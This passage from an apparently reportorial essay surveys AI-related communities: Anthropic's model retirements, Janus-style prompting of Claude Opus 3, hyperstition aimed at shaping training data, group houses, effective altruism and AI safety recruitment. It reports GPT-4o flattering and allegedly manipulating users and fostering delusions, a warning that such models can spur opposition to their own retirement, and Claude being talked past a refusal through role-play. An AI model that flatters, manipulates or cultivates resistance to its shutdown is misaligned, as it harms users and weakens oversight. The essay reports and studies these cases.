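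The funeral may have drawn attention to the users' side of the problem, but it probably deserves little credit for the policy. Anthropic had described the Opus 4 tests before the funeral, and the far larger GPT-4o protest came between the funeral and the announcement. Preserving weights is also cheap, as the company acknowledged, and costs much less than keeping a model available to users.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 3 is better evidence that admirers had some influence. The company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes it as "beloved by many users" and praises its philosophical monologues. In its retirement interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", and the company then began publishing weekly essays by it. The Decoder's *Anthropic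 can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that the company's reasons also included safety and uncertainty about the model's moral status. Anthropic's staff were fond of Opus 3, so outside admirers may not have needed to do much persuading. The company did not make the same exception for Claude 3 Sonnet, the model those admirers had mourned.

### Strange conversations and hyperstition

Opus 3 was also a favourite of the circle of people who publish strange conversations with language models. The circle's best-known member is the pseudonymous Janus, who posts on X as @repligate. Members share prompts that draw a model away from its usual role as a helpful assistant, then post the resulting text, which is often about consciousness, gods or the end of the world.

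Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, held two such conversations with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, one 43,000 words long and the other 14,000. He then analysed them with Beth Singler, an anthropologist who has done fieldwork among new religious movements. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces where the model's ideas and images came from and sets aside whether its claims were true.

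Shanahan took his opening prompts from the community. In the first, posted on LessWrong, the user tells Claude that nobody will see its answer if it whispers. In the second, inspired by a prompt from Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research, Claude plays an imaginary computer with godlike powers. In this role, Claude produced a "Maitreya-Claude", named after the future Buddha of Buddhist tradition, and wrote in capital letters. It drew on Hinduism, Gnosticism, *The Matrix* and decades of writing about superintelligence.

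The model sounded strange largely because Shanahan prompted it to. He introduced Maitreya, urged Claude to be "adventurous" and offered it imaginary tea, which Claude kept sipping. Claude stopped whispering when he did. When it refused to continue a scene about madness, he persuaded it by arguing that nothing in the role play would have later consequences. The two full transcripts show who introduced each idea, which a screenshot of one striking reply would not.

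Two conversations cannot show how Claude usually behaves, and Shanahan was an expert trying to get unusual results. The researchers asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on ideal answers about consciousness, but received no reply.

Outsiders found both the circle and its conversations puzzling. In April 2024 Holly Elmore of PauseAI US asked publicly what Janus was doing with Claude. One person compared Janus to a "spiritual entertainer", while another dismissed the posts as a bid for attention. Shanahan suggested that Janus was studying an unfamiliar kind of artefact, testing philosophical ideas, making art and having fun, and Janus agreed. Elmore complained of "mystery cult horror LARPing" (live-action role play), but later said she had come to like Janus.

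Some members also aim at what they call hyperstition, a belief or story that helps make itself true. For example, a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money. The term comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that Nick Land co-founded at Warwick University in the 1990s.

Companies train language models on text from the internet, including stories about AI, and a model can imitate the characters in those stories. If people publish more stories about kind machines, future models may be more likely to imitate kind machines, and those models' conversations can then become training data. Members can attempt this without any company's permission, although a company can exclude their posts from its training data.

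Shanahan and Singler describe this mechanism but do not test it. If the circle published 10 million words and a company trained a model on 10 trillion, the circle's writing would make up one word in a million. It could still affect the model more than that figure suggests, because relatively few other people write about what Claude might be like inside. Members disagree about what to publish. Some post menacing characters, on the theory that a model familiar with both good and evil roles is easier to steer towards the good ones.

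The study's most vivid example of hyperstition is a cryptocurrency promoted by a chatbot. Andy Ayrey created the chatbot, Terminal of Truths, and trained it partly on conversations between copies of Claude Opus. In 2024 it began posting prophecies about "Goatseus Maximus", a figure based on an obscene internet meme. An anonymous user created a cryptocurrency of that name, the chatbot's account endorsed it, and in little more than a week the coins were worth over $500 million in total. Belief alone can raise the price of such a coin, because it is worth whatever buyers think other people will pay for it, but it cannot make an AI system safe.

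### How a group can strengthen a belief

Chinese users of AI fortune-telling show more clearly how people confirm one another's readings. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who regularly ask AI about their future. They spent three weeks observing communities on WeChat, RedNote and the fortune-telling platform Cece, where they collected 1,842 posts.

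Users shared their readings, discussed the meanings, and often repeated a question with small changes until they got an answer they liked. Suppose a chatbot gives a favourable reading one time in three. Someone who asks five times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one (1 − (2/3)^5). If everybody posts only their favourite answer, readers will see mostly good news, and each new post will seem to confirm the others.

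People who wanted comfort or entertainment accepted the readings most readily, while people facing major decisions were more cautious. Some thought it an advantage that no human fortune-teller would judge them. Ling and colleagues also warn that a chatbot may carry out a harmful request that a traditional practitioner would refuse.

The same process could strengthen a belief that a chatbot is conscious. A user asks leading questions, the model's replies follow the theme, and the user posts the most impressive one. Others try the same prompt and get similar results. They may take this as independent confirmation, though the prompt itself could have produced the similarity. Neither study measured what people believed before they joined, which would be necessary to show that belief grows this way.

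### Harm, and what members say in their defence

The evidence closest to a clinical assessment concerns individual users of ChatGPT. The New York Times examined 300 hours of one man's conversations, during which he briefly became convinced that he had found a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of them thought the man was having "a manic episode with psychotic features". Reading a transcript cannot show whether the chatbot caused the episode or worsened one that had already begun.

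The Wall Street Journal searched 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The chatbot often wrote about spirals, sigils and "recursion". People choose which conversations to post, so nobody can tell from them how common such delusions are.

Families have also sued OpenAI since August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions. According to Clubic, several of the people who died had discussed suicide with the model at length. These are allegations, but OpenAI has admitted a related fault. In April 2025, it withdrew an update because the update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The lawsuits may also have given the company a reason to retire the model despite petitions to keep it.

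None of this shows that joining a community made anyone worse. Other members might encourage a delusion or be the first to notice that someone needs help.

Members object most to being treated as ill. "This is not stubbornness, not delusion, and not a disease," one wrote in a post that ITHome quoted in Chinese. In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to this stigma. An OpenAI employee had given them some cause when he wrote in November 2025 that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment a safety problem. That could be true of some users, but it would be unfair to treat every protest as a symptom, because then nothing users said could count in their favour.

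Many users say the model helped them through depression or anxiety, and some autistic users say it helped them organise their thoughts. These accounts are as anecdotal as most of the accounts of harm. Wu summarises earlier research on the companion app Replika that gives them some support. In that research, 18 users told interviewers that their relationships with the chatbot could be rewarding and good for their well-being. People who had given up on the app or been hurt by it would be less likely to appear in such a sample.

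## Field reports: group houses, parties and events

Many people who build AI, or hope to, pay high rents to live together in group houses. In September 2026 The New York Times' *The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side* identified at least ten such houses for technology workers in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, with many others operating quietly. A room can cost $10,000 a month, and some houses have more than 40 people waiting for each room. The article draws on police reports, court records and the accounts of more than 20 people in the AI industry.

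### What the rent buys

In 2016 residents of Mission Control, a "hacker house" for young programmers in San Francisco, paid $950 to $1,450 a month and slept on mattresses on the floor. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, a 2024 report by Ruiz and You on the city's group houses, uses it as an example of the older, shabbier kind. The most expensive group-house rooms now cost about seven times as much as the most expensive at Mission Control. A co-founder of several group houses told Ruiz and You that landlords could charge little extra because tenants in their twenties already paid so much.

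Saunas and cleaners account for some of the increase, but Xataka's *Hay una mansión en Silicon Valley donde la élite de la IA* argues that tenants are mainly paying for contacts. One former resident of AGI House, the best known of these houses, told The New York Times that she had met AI executives and the musician Grimes there, and probably wouldn't have met them otherwise.

Contacts can lead to money. When Mission Local toured San Francisco's AI venues in autumn 2023, many start-ups from Europe and Asia had paid at least $20,000 for a convention booth where they could talk to investors. A local founder might sit next to one at an evening event. DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, got started partly through a personal contact. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Google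 bought the company for $650 million less than four years later (*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025)).

Living together also lets people judge one another. Some houses let a candidate sublet a room for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether they can stay. By then the residents know whether the candidate keeps promises and how they behave when tired, which would help anyone choosing a business partner. The vote also lets residents control who joins their conversations, whereas almost anyone can reply to a public post on X.

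Some of those conversations may concern unreleased work. Residents often include start-up founders and engineers from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a founder could talk to someone who knows what the next model can do. A hint could save a start-up months of work on a feature that OpenAI is about to release for free. None of these field reports documents such a leak, but both people would have good reasons not to disclose one.

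In January 2023 an investor tweeted that AI seemed to be the only part of the start-up world that required people to be there in person, and that anyone outside San Francisco was at a disadvantage. She later implied that she had been partly joking, according to *Silicon Valley is old news* (Morris, 2023). If she was right, the need to be there in person would help explain why online forums have not replaced the critical mass that Claude Fischer thought cities provide.

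### AGI House

AGI House is an 18,000-square-foot mansion beside a golf course in Hillsborough, a wealthy Silicon Valley town. Its founder, a former Google researcher, wanted 20 AI hackers "living in the same epic house for three months", according to *AI Community Linked to Disturbing Culture of Sexual Assault* (Landymore, 2026), which summarizes the newspaper's investigation. He had already co-founded a house called Genesis and originally named this one NeoGenesis. It became AGI House after ChatGPT made AI famous.

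A venture capitalist has managed the house since 2023. It has held hackathons with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has attended events there. The house's website lists Marc Andreessen and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as backers, but a representative for Andreessen told The New York Times that he was not involved. Famous names help such a house attract tenants, so its own list of backers needs checking.

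Police have logged 37 incidents at AGI House since 2022, at least 17 of them linked to complaints about large parties and events. In December 2025 a woman told police that a male resident had pressured her to have sex and that she had climbed over a gate to escape. At least four times that year, someone asked police to check on a person's welfare. The manager told a newspaper he wasn't aware of any police reports and has claimed in court documents that he tried to curb the partying.

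Landymore also describes a more serious allegation about Genesis. A woman who had lived in four technology houses accused a former Genesis resident of rape and assault in a report to police, and the case was still under investigation in September 2026. This allegation had not led to a conviction, and neither had the complaints and police visits that Xataka describes at AGI House.

The 37 incidents in under five years average about eight a year. Nobody has published comparable figures for other mansions that hold large parties, so it is hard to tell whether that is unusual. The total is also a poor measure of danger, because it counts a noise complaint the same as a woman's escape over a gate. A second Hillsborough mansion that hosted AI parties between 2021 and 2024 had at least 20 police visits, mostly over noise. Its owner later claimed $200,000 in damages, partly for a rodent infestation.

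Combining home and work could make abuse harder to report. AGI House is connected to a venture capital fund, so a resident who complained about a housemate might fear losing a room, friends and investors at once. Founders' attitude to meeting people may add to the risk. Ruiz and You found that founders saw "limited downside to meeting the wrong person" and "uncapped upside to meeting the right person", which is sensible when choosing whom to talk to at a party but dangerous when choosing housemates.

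### Other ways to pay for a room

Some hacker houses choose residents much as a university chooses students. HF0, a start-up accelerator, took over a mansion built for San Francisco's archbishop and gave ten start-ups at a time 12 weeks there. The residency ended with a demonstration day, according to The New York Times' *A Week With the Wild Children of the A.I. Boom* (2023). One of HF0's founders had lived in monasteries and wanted programmers to have the same freedom from distraction. Residents are supposed to be unusually productive during their stay. HF0 also covers the cost of egg freezing for female founders.

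The rationalists and the AI safety community have Lighthaven, a seven-building campus in Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, has operated it since 2023. Event organisers pay roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, or less if Lightcone thinks their project is good for the world (*The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*). At those rates, a two-day conference for 200 people would cost between $40,000 and $100,000. Some small groups may therefore be able to meet only with a discount, and Lightcone can use discounts to favour some causes without turning others away.

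Donors cover much of the rest of Lighthaven's costs. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, about $500,000 of Lightcone's funding went to Lighthaven in one year, when it ran more than 35 programmes and large events with many thousands of attendees. That is a subsidy of up to $14,000 per event. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also provided a mortgage that paid for part of the renovation. Organisers decide who attends their events, which have included MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

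In a 2024 appeal for $3 million, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone called itself the "primary infrastructure provider" for both communities. It was raising money and had reason to stress its own importance, but if it ran out of money, the communities would lose their main forum and a place to meet.

The fee at a members' club helps determine who comes. Shack15, in San Francisco's Ferry Building, charged nearly $2,000 a year in 2023 and attracted investors in smart casual suits. Mission Local found that most founders of very new AI companies lacked the money or connections to get in. The Commons, a basement club in the Hayes Valley neighbourhood, attracted people in their twenties. They took off their shoes and sat on the floor for a talk about art and technology, then asked one another what they were working on.

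The Commons lets visitors meet the same people repeatedly, though it doesn't give them the months of observation that a shared house does. One of its co-founders told Ruiz and You that good community design aims for these repeated meetings. A regular visitor said that expecting to find like-minded people made it easier to approach strangers. In 2024 the club's founders joined an effort to fund more shared spaces nearby.

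Cheaper places depend on volunteers. Noisebridge, an anarchist workshop in the Mission district, had an AI group with more than 400 members who read papers together and showed each other their projects. The group's weekly meeting stopped when its founder needed time for other things, including looking for a job.

People can attend sponsored events without living in a group house or belonging to a club. San Francisco Tech Week, sponsored by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and other companies, has dozens of events a day, including panels with company founders and early-morning plunges into the bay. At one networking event, people could have microchips painted onto their fingernails and share their contact details by tapping someone's phone.

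Visitors also hear optimism about AI. In *What are they saying about AI at San Francisco Tech Week?*, a founder told Ruwitch that people elsewhere see headlines about AI taking their jobs and killing everyone, while people in San Francisco see "really great people" doing interesting things with it. His colleagues may well be admirable, but that isn't evidence that anyone will be able to control a superintelligence. But people at the event also worried that investment would dry up and that AI would take programmers' jobs, and one panel discussed how to afford living in the city.

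### What Burning Man did for Google

Burning Man is an annual festival in the Nevada desert where participants build a temporary city, fill it with art and burn a giant effigy of a man. When Fred Turner, a communication scholar at Stanford, studied it, many Silicon Valley engineers were paying a lot to spend a week there every August. Turner (2009) argued in *Burning Man at Google* that the festival made the values of the engineers' working lives feel meaningful, as churches had once done for industrial workers.

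He began with a change in how technology companies made things. Engineers increasingly moved between temporary teams, shared unfinished ideas and worked partly for reputation. This system needed a place where people could find each other and see each other's work. It also needed someone to pay for their time, and a sense of common purpose that made their contributions feel like gifts.

Google asked engineers to spend 20% of their time on projects of their own choosing, and its managers found that half of the products launched in the second half of 2005 had begun that way. Google News started when an engineer wrote a program to collect stories for himself and emailed it to his colleagues.

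At Burning Man, engineers could work in much the same way without a manager. One group, the Mad Scientists, had a core of 10 to 12 people, almost all of them engineers. In 2006 they built a ring of lights around the effigy, and when the project went almost $20,000 over budget, they paid the difference themselves. A Google programmer who performed with fire said that few people could appreciate good code, but "just about everybody" at the festival could see what he was doing. He said that doing something impressive there "will open a lot of doors".

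Such reputations mattered because people changed jobs often. Turner cites survey data showing that about 2.5% of college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs each month. If everyone had been equally likely to move, about 26% would have changed jobs at least once in a year (1 − 0.975^12). Someone who met a hundred engineers in the desert would soon know people at many new companies. Google hired Schmidt as chief executive in 2001 partly because he went to Burning Man.

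Group houses borrowed directly from the festival. Ruiz and You found house charters that quoted its principles, including "participation" and "communal effort". Hackathons also let strangers see what a programmer can build, as the festival did.

The difference is who pays and what they expect in return. The Mad Scientists spent their own money on something they could not sell, whereas investors sponsor Tech Week and accelerators want successful companies. But the festival was not entirely separate from business. In 2006 some of its longtime participants began working unpaid with Google on a virtual version of the desert city, and they hoped the company would also develop new mapping tools there.

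Money later became more visible at the festival. In an interview with Stanford News (2018), Turner described it as "visibly suffused by capital" and wanted to study why systems designed for utopian ends "lose their political mojo". AGI House would be a good place to continue that study, since its manager and a former manager are now in court over who owns the brand.

### A rave and a picnic

Effective accelerationists had a reputation as a Twitter movement, but they also met in person. In November 2023, hundreds of people went to an exclusive e/acc club night, where they danced under banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE" and "COME AND TAKE IT". Guillaume Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that an AI engineer had recently organised a smaller gathering of about 65 people, including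 well-known founders and investors.

People who attended e/acc events did not necessarily share the movement's beliefs. Dodds reports that Grimes, who was a DJ at the club night, said she "deeply disagree[s]" with e/acc's ideas and wanted to promote discussion in "enemy territory". Some of the dancers may have come only to hear her.

The parties also don't seem to have led to much that lasted. Malcolm Collins, a leader of a movement that encourages people to have more children, looked to e/acc for allies and found no "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that". E/acc did hold some meetings, but it lacked the institutions its opponents had. Effective altruists had held their first international summit in 2013, in an Oakland group house that was also the headquarters of a start-up with close ties to the rationalists. E/acc had no campus where it could invite people back each year,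 and it depended on somebody paying for the next party. That may be one reason the e/acc label was easy to abandon.

The AI safety community's gatherings can be just as informal. Soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a community organiser invited people to a Sunday picnic in a San Francisco park, chosen because it lies between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* reports that the organiser wondered why people from the two companies couldn't "just meet at a park in between them and work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon, from start-ups, large technology companies, nonprofits and activist groups. None of those quoted in the report worked for OpenAI or Anthropic.

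The picnic brought together people who disagreed. A researcher at a software company called safety an engineering problem and thought better cybersecurity would help a great deal, though she also supported international cooperation to slow the race. A protest organiser who had spent over a month demonstrating outside OpenAI "pretty strongly" disagreed and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. A third guest wanted companies to be liable for harm, as owners of dangerous animals are. He had turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 a year to take an AI safety fellowship at a third of the salary. He made that choice before the picnic, but knowing others who take the danger as seriously might help him stick to it.

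The protest organiser told Marketplace that he now steps in front of moving cars at crossings because he thinks saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of getting hit. If every collision were fatal, this would make sense only for someone with less than about 32 years to live, which is ten seconds times 100 million. He expects AI to leave him much less time than that. A survey might record his p(doom) but would probably miss this effect on his behaviour.

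### What reporters miss

Reporters can describe the same house in nearly opposite ways. Before the police reports became public, the AI newsletter Ben's Bites summarised an account of AGI House under its present manager in which residents worked more than 16 hours a day and could not drink alcohol. Residents may have worked hard during the week and held parties at weekends, or the house may have changed. A reporter who tours the house with its manager will also see different things from one who reads police files, and neither has observed a typical evening.

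Some writers belong to the scene they describe. Lydia You spent three months in HF0's programme. She and her co-author, Ruiz, disclose this and say that Ruiz reported and wrote the section on HF0. Her experience probably helped them get interviews, but it could also have made the scene's assumptions seem more normal.

These stories rarely include people who live quietly or move out. A researcher at Anthropic who goes home to her family in the suburbs gives a reporter much less to write about. The founder of Solaris, a group of houses for ambitious AI founders, had moved into an ordinary shared flat by the age of 27 because he no longer enjoyed living with 30 people. If the ten houses The New York Times identified have 20 residents each, they hold 200 people in an industry that employs many thousands in the region.

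Few counts of visitors exist. Turner interviewed 25 longtime festival participants and spent four days at Burning Man in each of two years, but he couldn't say what share of the crowd worked in technology because nobody had kept statistics on their jobs. Lightcone used keycards to count weekly visitors in 2022 at an office it ran before Lighthaven. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* estimates that including guests would raise those counts by 30% to 50%, and that 500 to 600 people used the offices in all. Rent, food and drink cost about $105,000 a month. Lightcone's records don't show whether anyone changed careers or found a collaborator because of a visit.

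It is harder still to show that meetings changed what companies did. Sergey Brin's attendance at a hackathon doesn't show that anyone there influenced Google. Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel is stronger evidence because a specific investment followed, but the founders might have found another backer without Yudkowsky's help.

Because the houses have long waiting lists, a researcher could compare people who narrowly won a room with those who narrowly missed one, and see which group raised more money or changed jobs more often over the next two years. This would be a better test than comparing residents with everyone else, because the houses choose people who already seem likely to succeed.

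## Ethnographies and interviews: how people are recruited and kept

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting people at AI events who worried about superintelligence and seemed close-knit but outside the mainstream. In 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund began giving such people large grants, she wanted to know what the money would do for them. Two years later, Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*.

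They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", which they define as a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined how its members recruit one another and decide what is true, and described four mechanisms:

- Online community-building. Forums let a stranger read the arguments and join in, and career advisers then suggest which jobs to take.
- Forecasting. Members publish estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability.
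- Research papers. Members often share work on their own forums without waiting for peer review.
- Prize competitions. A prize can draw people from outside the community to questions that it considers important.

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another. For example, a student who believes a forecast that AI will outdo human researchers within five years may change careers and write a safety paper, which the next forecaster then cites. If they all started from the same assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

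Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching. They treated it as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what its backers hoped to achieve. She also complained that the community now attracted more criticism but still faced "no accountability". Her group had a second project under way, on alignment researchers' daily work, according to a talk notice from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy.

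Kevin Frazier, a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, cites the study but thinks the community is harder to dismiss as insular. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), he points to its members in many countries and professions, including people who build AI and could lose money if governments regulated it. This is a fair point about who belongs, but people from different countries and professions can still have read the same few books, and Frazier himself says that many members arrived through effective altruism.

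Other members defend insularity because it lets them move faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual conferences. One of them supports most of what Ahmed says: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

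Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine openly discussed their own limitations. Navaie assessed the papers by himself and has a larger study in progress. He also says independent checking is limited in mainstream AI research, so this sample can't show that the safety community is any worse.

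### One recruit's path

Ahmed and her colleagues begin their paper with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. Sonia Joseph, a researcher at McGill University and Meta, came through the community by a different route.

At 14, Joseph started reading *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 660,000-word novel in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, she says the book attracts outsiders, such as a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion and finds "a community that is really accepting". The novel contains little about AI policy, but a reader who likes it can move on to Yudkowsky's essays and then to his arguments about superintelligence.

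Many newcomers then take an introductory course, such as those run by the nonprofit BlueDot. Students spend some evenings on the course and meet others considering the same career change.

The next step, getting into MATS, is much harder. This training programme for AI safety researchers pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025, and Transformer reported that the programme was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which admits about one applicant in 25. Top researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose the participants, so a place can lead to a job there. Joseph got in and spent the summer of 2024 at Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley. She considers programmes like MATS a more important way into AI safety than academia.

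Personal contacts help fellows find work after the fellowship ends. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. The people fellows meet over three months of lunches at Lighthaven may therefore help them get a job as much as their research does.

Figures for how many people complete this path are old or second-hand. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a summary of other people's estimates, says that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 students went on to work full-time in AI safety, citing an analysis of that year's students. Those students had enrolled by about the time ChatGPT came out, and courses now attract a much larger and probably more casual audience. The summary also estimates that each career change costs $5,000 to $40,000, with short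 technical courses such as ARENA at the low end and MATS at the high end, and that 1,100 people worked full-time in the field in 2025, about 600 of them in technical jobs.

Someone who signs up for a course on AI safety may already have decided to work in the field, so conversion rates and costs don't measure how many people the programmes recruited. Suppose MATS spends $40,000 for each participant who changes career, and half of those participants would have found similar jobs without it. The cost of each additional researcher is then $80,000. To estimate the real share, someone would have to find out what happened to the applicants MATS turned down.

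### Why people stay

Ahmed has met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. People gather at Lighthaven on Tuesday evenings to discuss Yudkowsky's essays, and each December hundreds of rationalists celebrate the winter solstice with songs about technology and humanity's future. Ozy Brennan, the critic of the TESCREAL thesis, hosted a recent solstice celebration and warned that if humanity failed, "100 percent of the children will die, and so will everyone else." Joseph said her summer at Lighthaven felt "mythic."

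Some researchers live with, date and work with other members, and a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds many of the jobs. A person who stops believing that AI might kill everyone could therefore lose a salary, a flat and a partner within a few months. Such ties aren't unique to this community, since most people have friends in similar jobs and academics marry one another too. But they do mean that continued membership isn't proof that someone still finds the arguments convincing.

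Status on the forums also depends on other members. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough. This keeps discussion at a high level, but it may also exclude a professor with good objections who hasn't spent a year posting on LessWrong.

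### Recruitment without a pathway

Effective accelerationism had no course or mentorship program equivalent to BlueDot or MATS. Most of what we know about how people joined comes from the founders' recollections and from reporters, and there is much less evidence about why they stayed or left.

E/acc may not have needed a pathway, because AI companies were already recruiting the people it appealed to. An engineer who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has a stronger reason than a sceptic to apply to OpenAI. Once hired, the engineer can do what e/acc recommends by going to work. This could fill a company with believers even if nobody from any movement had spoken to them.

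Money also attracts sceptics. Transformer estimates that the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so someone who thinks superintelligence is nonsense might still take a job there to pay off a student loan.

### Gleiberman's two versions of effective altruism

The anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman spent four years observing effective altruists online. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) draws on 4,836 texts, including 849 posts and comments from the EA Forum and 242 from LessWrong. She created no accounts and stayed out of private channels. She decided against interviewing members because the movement publishes guides on how to speak to journalists and researchers, and she thought people would be franker with one another.

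She occasionally asked organisations to confirm facts, and some did not answer. For example, she asked the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises much of the movement, whether it had bought a country house called Wytham Abbey for about £15 million. It asked why she wanted to know, and stopped replying when she explained. She got the title deeds from the land registry.

Gleiberman argues that the movement's leaders long used the same words to mean different things to different audiences. In books for the public, "impartiality" meant that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child in Manchester, so readers should pay for mosquito nets. Among committed members, it meant that people born in a million years matter as much as people alive now, so the priority should be to prevent human extinction. "Evidence" meant randomised trials to the public, but to committed members it often meant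 expected-value calculations, which multiply the size of a benefit by its estimated probability.

The Centre for Effective Altruism pictured recruitment as a funnel. A large audience enters at the top, and fewer people remain at each stage as they become followers, participants, contributors and finally core members. People near the top usually cared about global poverty, while those at the bottom were more likely to care about AI. According to the movement's own 2017 survey, poverty was the most relatable cause for newcomers, and AI became more appealing "with time and further exposure".

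Some members intended newcomers to hear about saving lives before they heard about extinction. In a 2011 forum discussion about the new careers organisation that became 80,000 Hours, a leader of Giving What We Can advised it to talk in public about saving lives and let committed members hear about extinction. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that extinction risk could not be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was "immediately comprehensible as Good". Brennan disagreed in 2017, telling members to name whichever cause they really thought best and complaining that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's institute were writing introductions about global poverty.

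Recruits disagree about whether anyone misled them. One member came for the poverty charities and took several years to accept the case for the far future, but wrote, "I never felt duped or bait-and-switched." Jan Kulveit, who now runs a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, agreed with the emphasis on AI but was uneasy about how he had found out about it. With some exaggeration, he compared the movement's communications to "a conspiracy or a church".

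Gleiberman concludes that people who move down the funnel are "being indoctrinated into a belief system". Her documents show that some leaders chose their examples strategically, and are better evidence of this than interviews would have been, because the writers weren't addressing her. But the documents don't establish indoctrination, since a person can be right to accept a good argument from somebody with a hidden motive. The AI material was also public, as she acknowledges, and 80,000 Hours had listed AI among the world's most pressing problems for years. Some ambiguity is also inherent in the idea of doing the most good, since people who share that aim can disagree about whether anyone can predict the far future.

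People leaving could also explain the survey pattern. If a group has 100 people who care about poverty and 10 who care about AI, and 60 of the first kind leave, the share who care about AI rises from 9% to 20% without anyone changing their mind. Gleiberman's forum posts can't show how often this happened, because people who lose interest in a movement rarely post about it on the movement's forum.

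Her account also fits the years before 2023 better than the present. Someone who applies to MATS today knows from the application form that the subject is AI.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking whether AI will soon do AI research itself. If it could, each generation of AI might build a better one faster than the last, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were at universities. The other five came from nonprofits, a start-up and large technology companies.

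Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewers had invited 182 people, so the true share of all those invited could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who declined disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed. People who find the subject silly were probably more likely to ignore the email invitation.

The sample also leans towards the safety community. Ten participants came through recommendations from earlier participants or through contacts made at MATS, a programme that all three interviewers list as an affiliation. Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which would have reduced this lean. The problem was worse in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 interview project, because everyone interviewed already took the risk of extinction at least somewhat seriously. Many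 interviewees criticised MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but nobody from MIRI was available to respond.

In the 2025 interviews, company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing methods, while university researchers more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

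All the participants at companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and one was impressed that leaders raised the dangers on their own initiative. At universities, raising the subject could damage a person's reputation. One doctoral student said that people who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

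Company participants also said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. More sceptical participants noted that the companies answer to investors, so they have an incentive to exaggerate. Both remarks are plausible, but they are participants' accounts of their colleagues, and the interviewers did not measure how many people had moved or what they had believed beforehand.

Field read and labelled the transcripts alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies whose researchers the team set out to interview. There is no sign that this biased the sorting, but a second human reader would have been a useful check.

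### A reporter inside the scene

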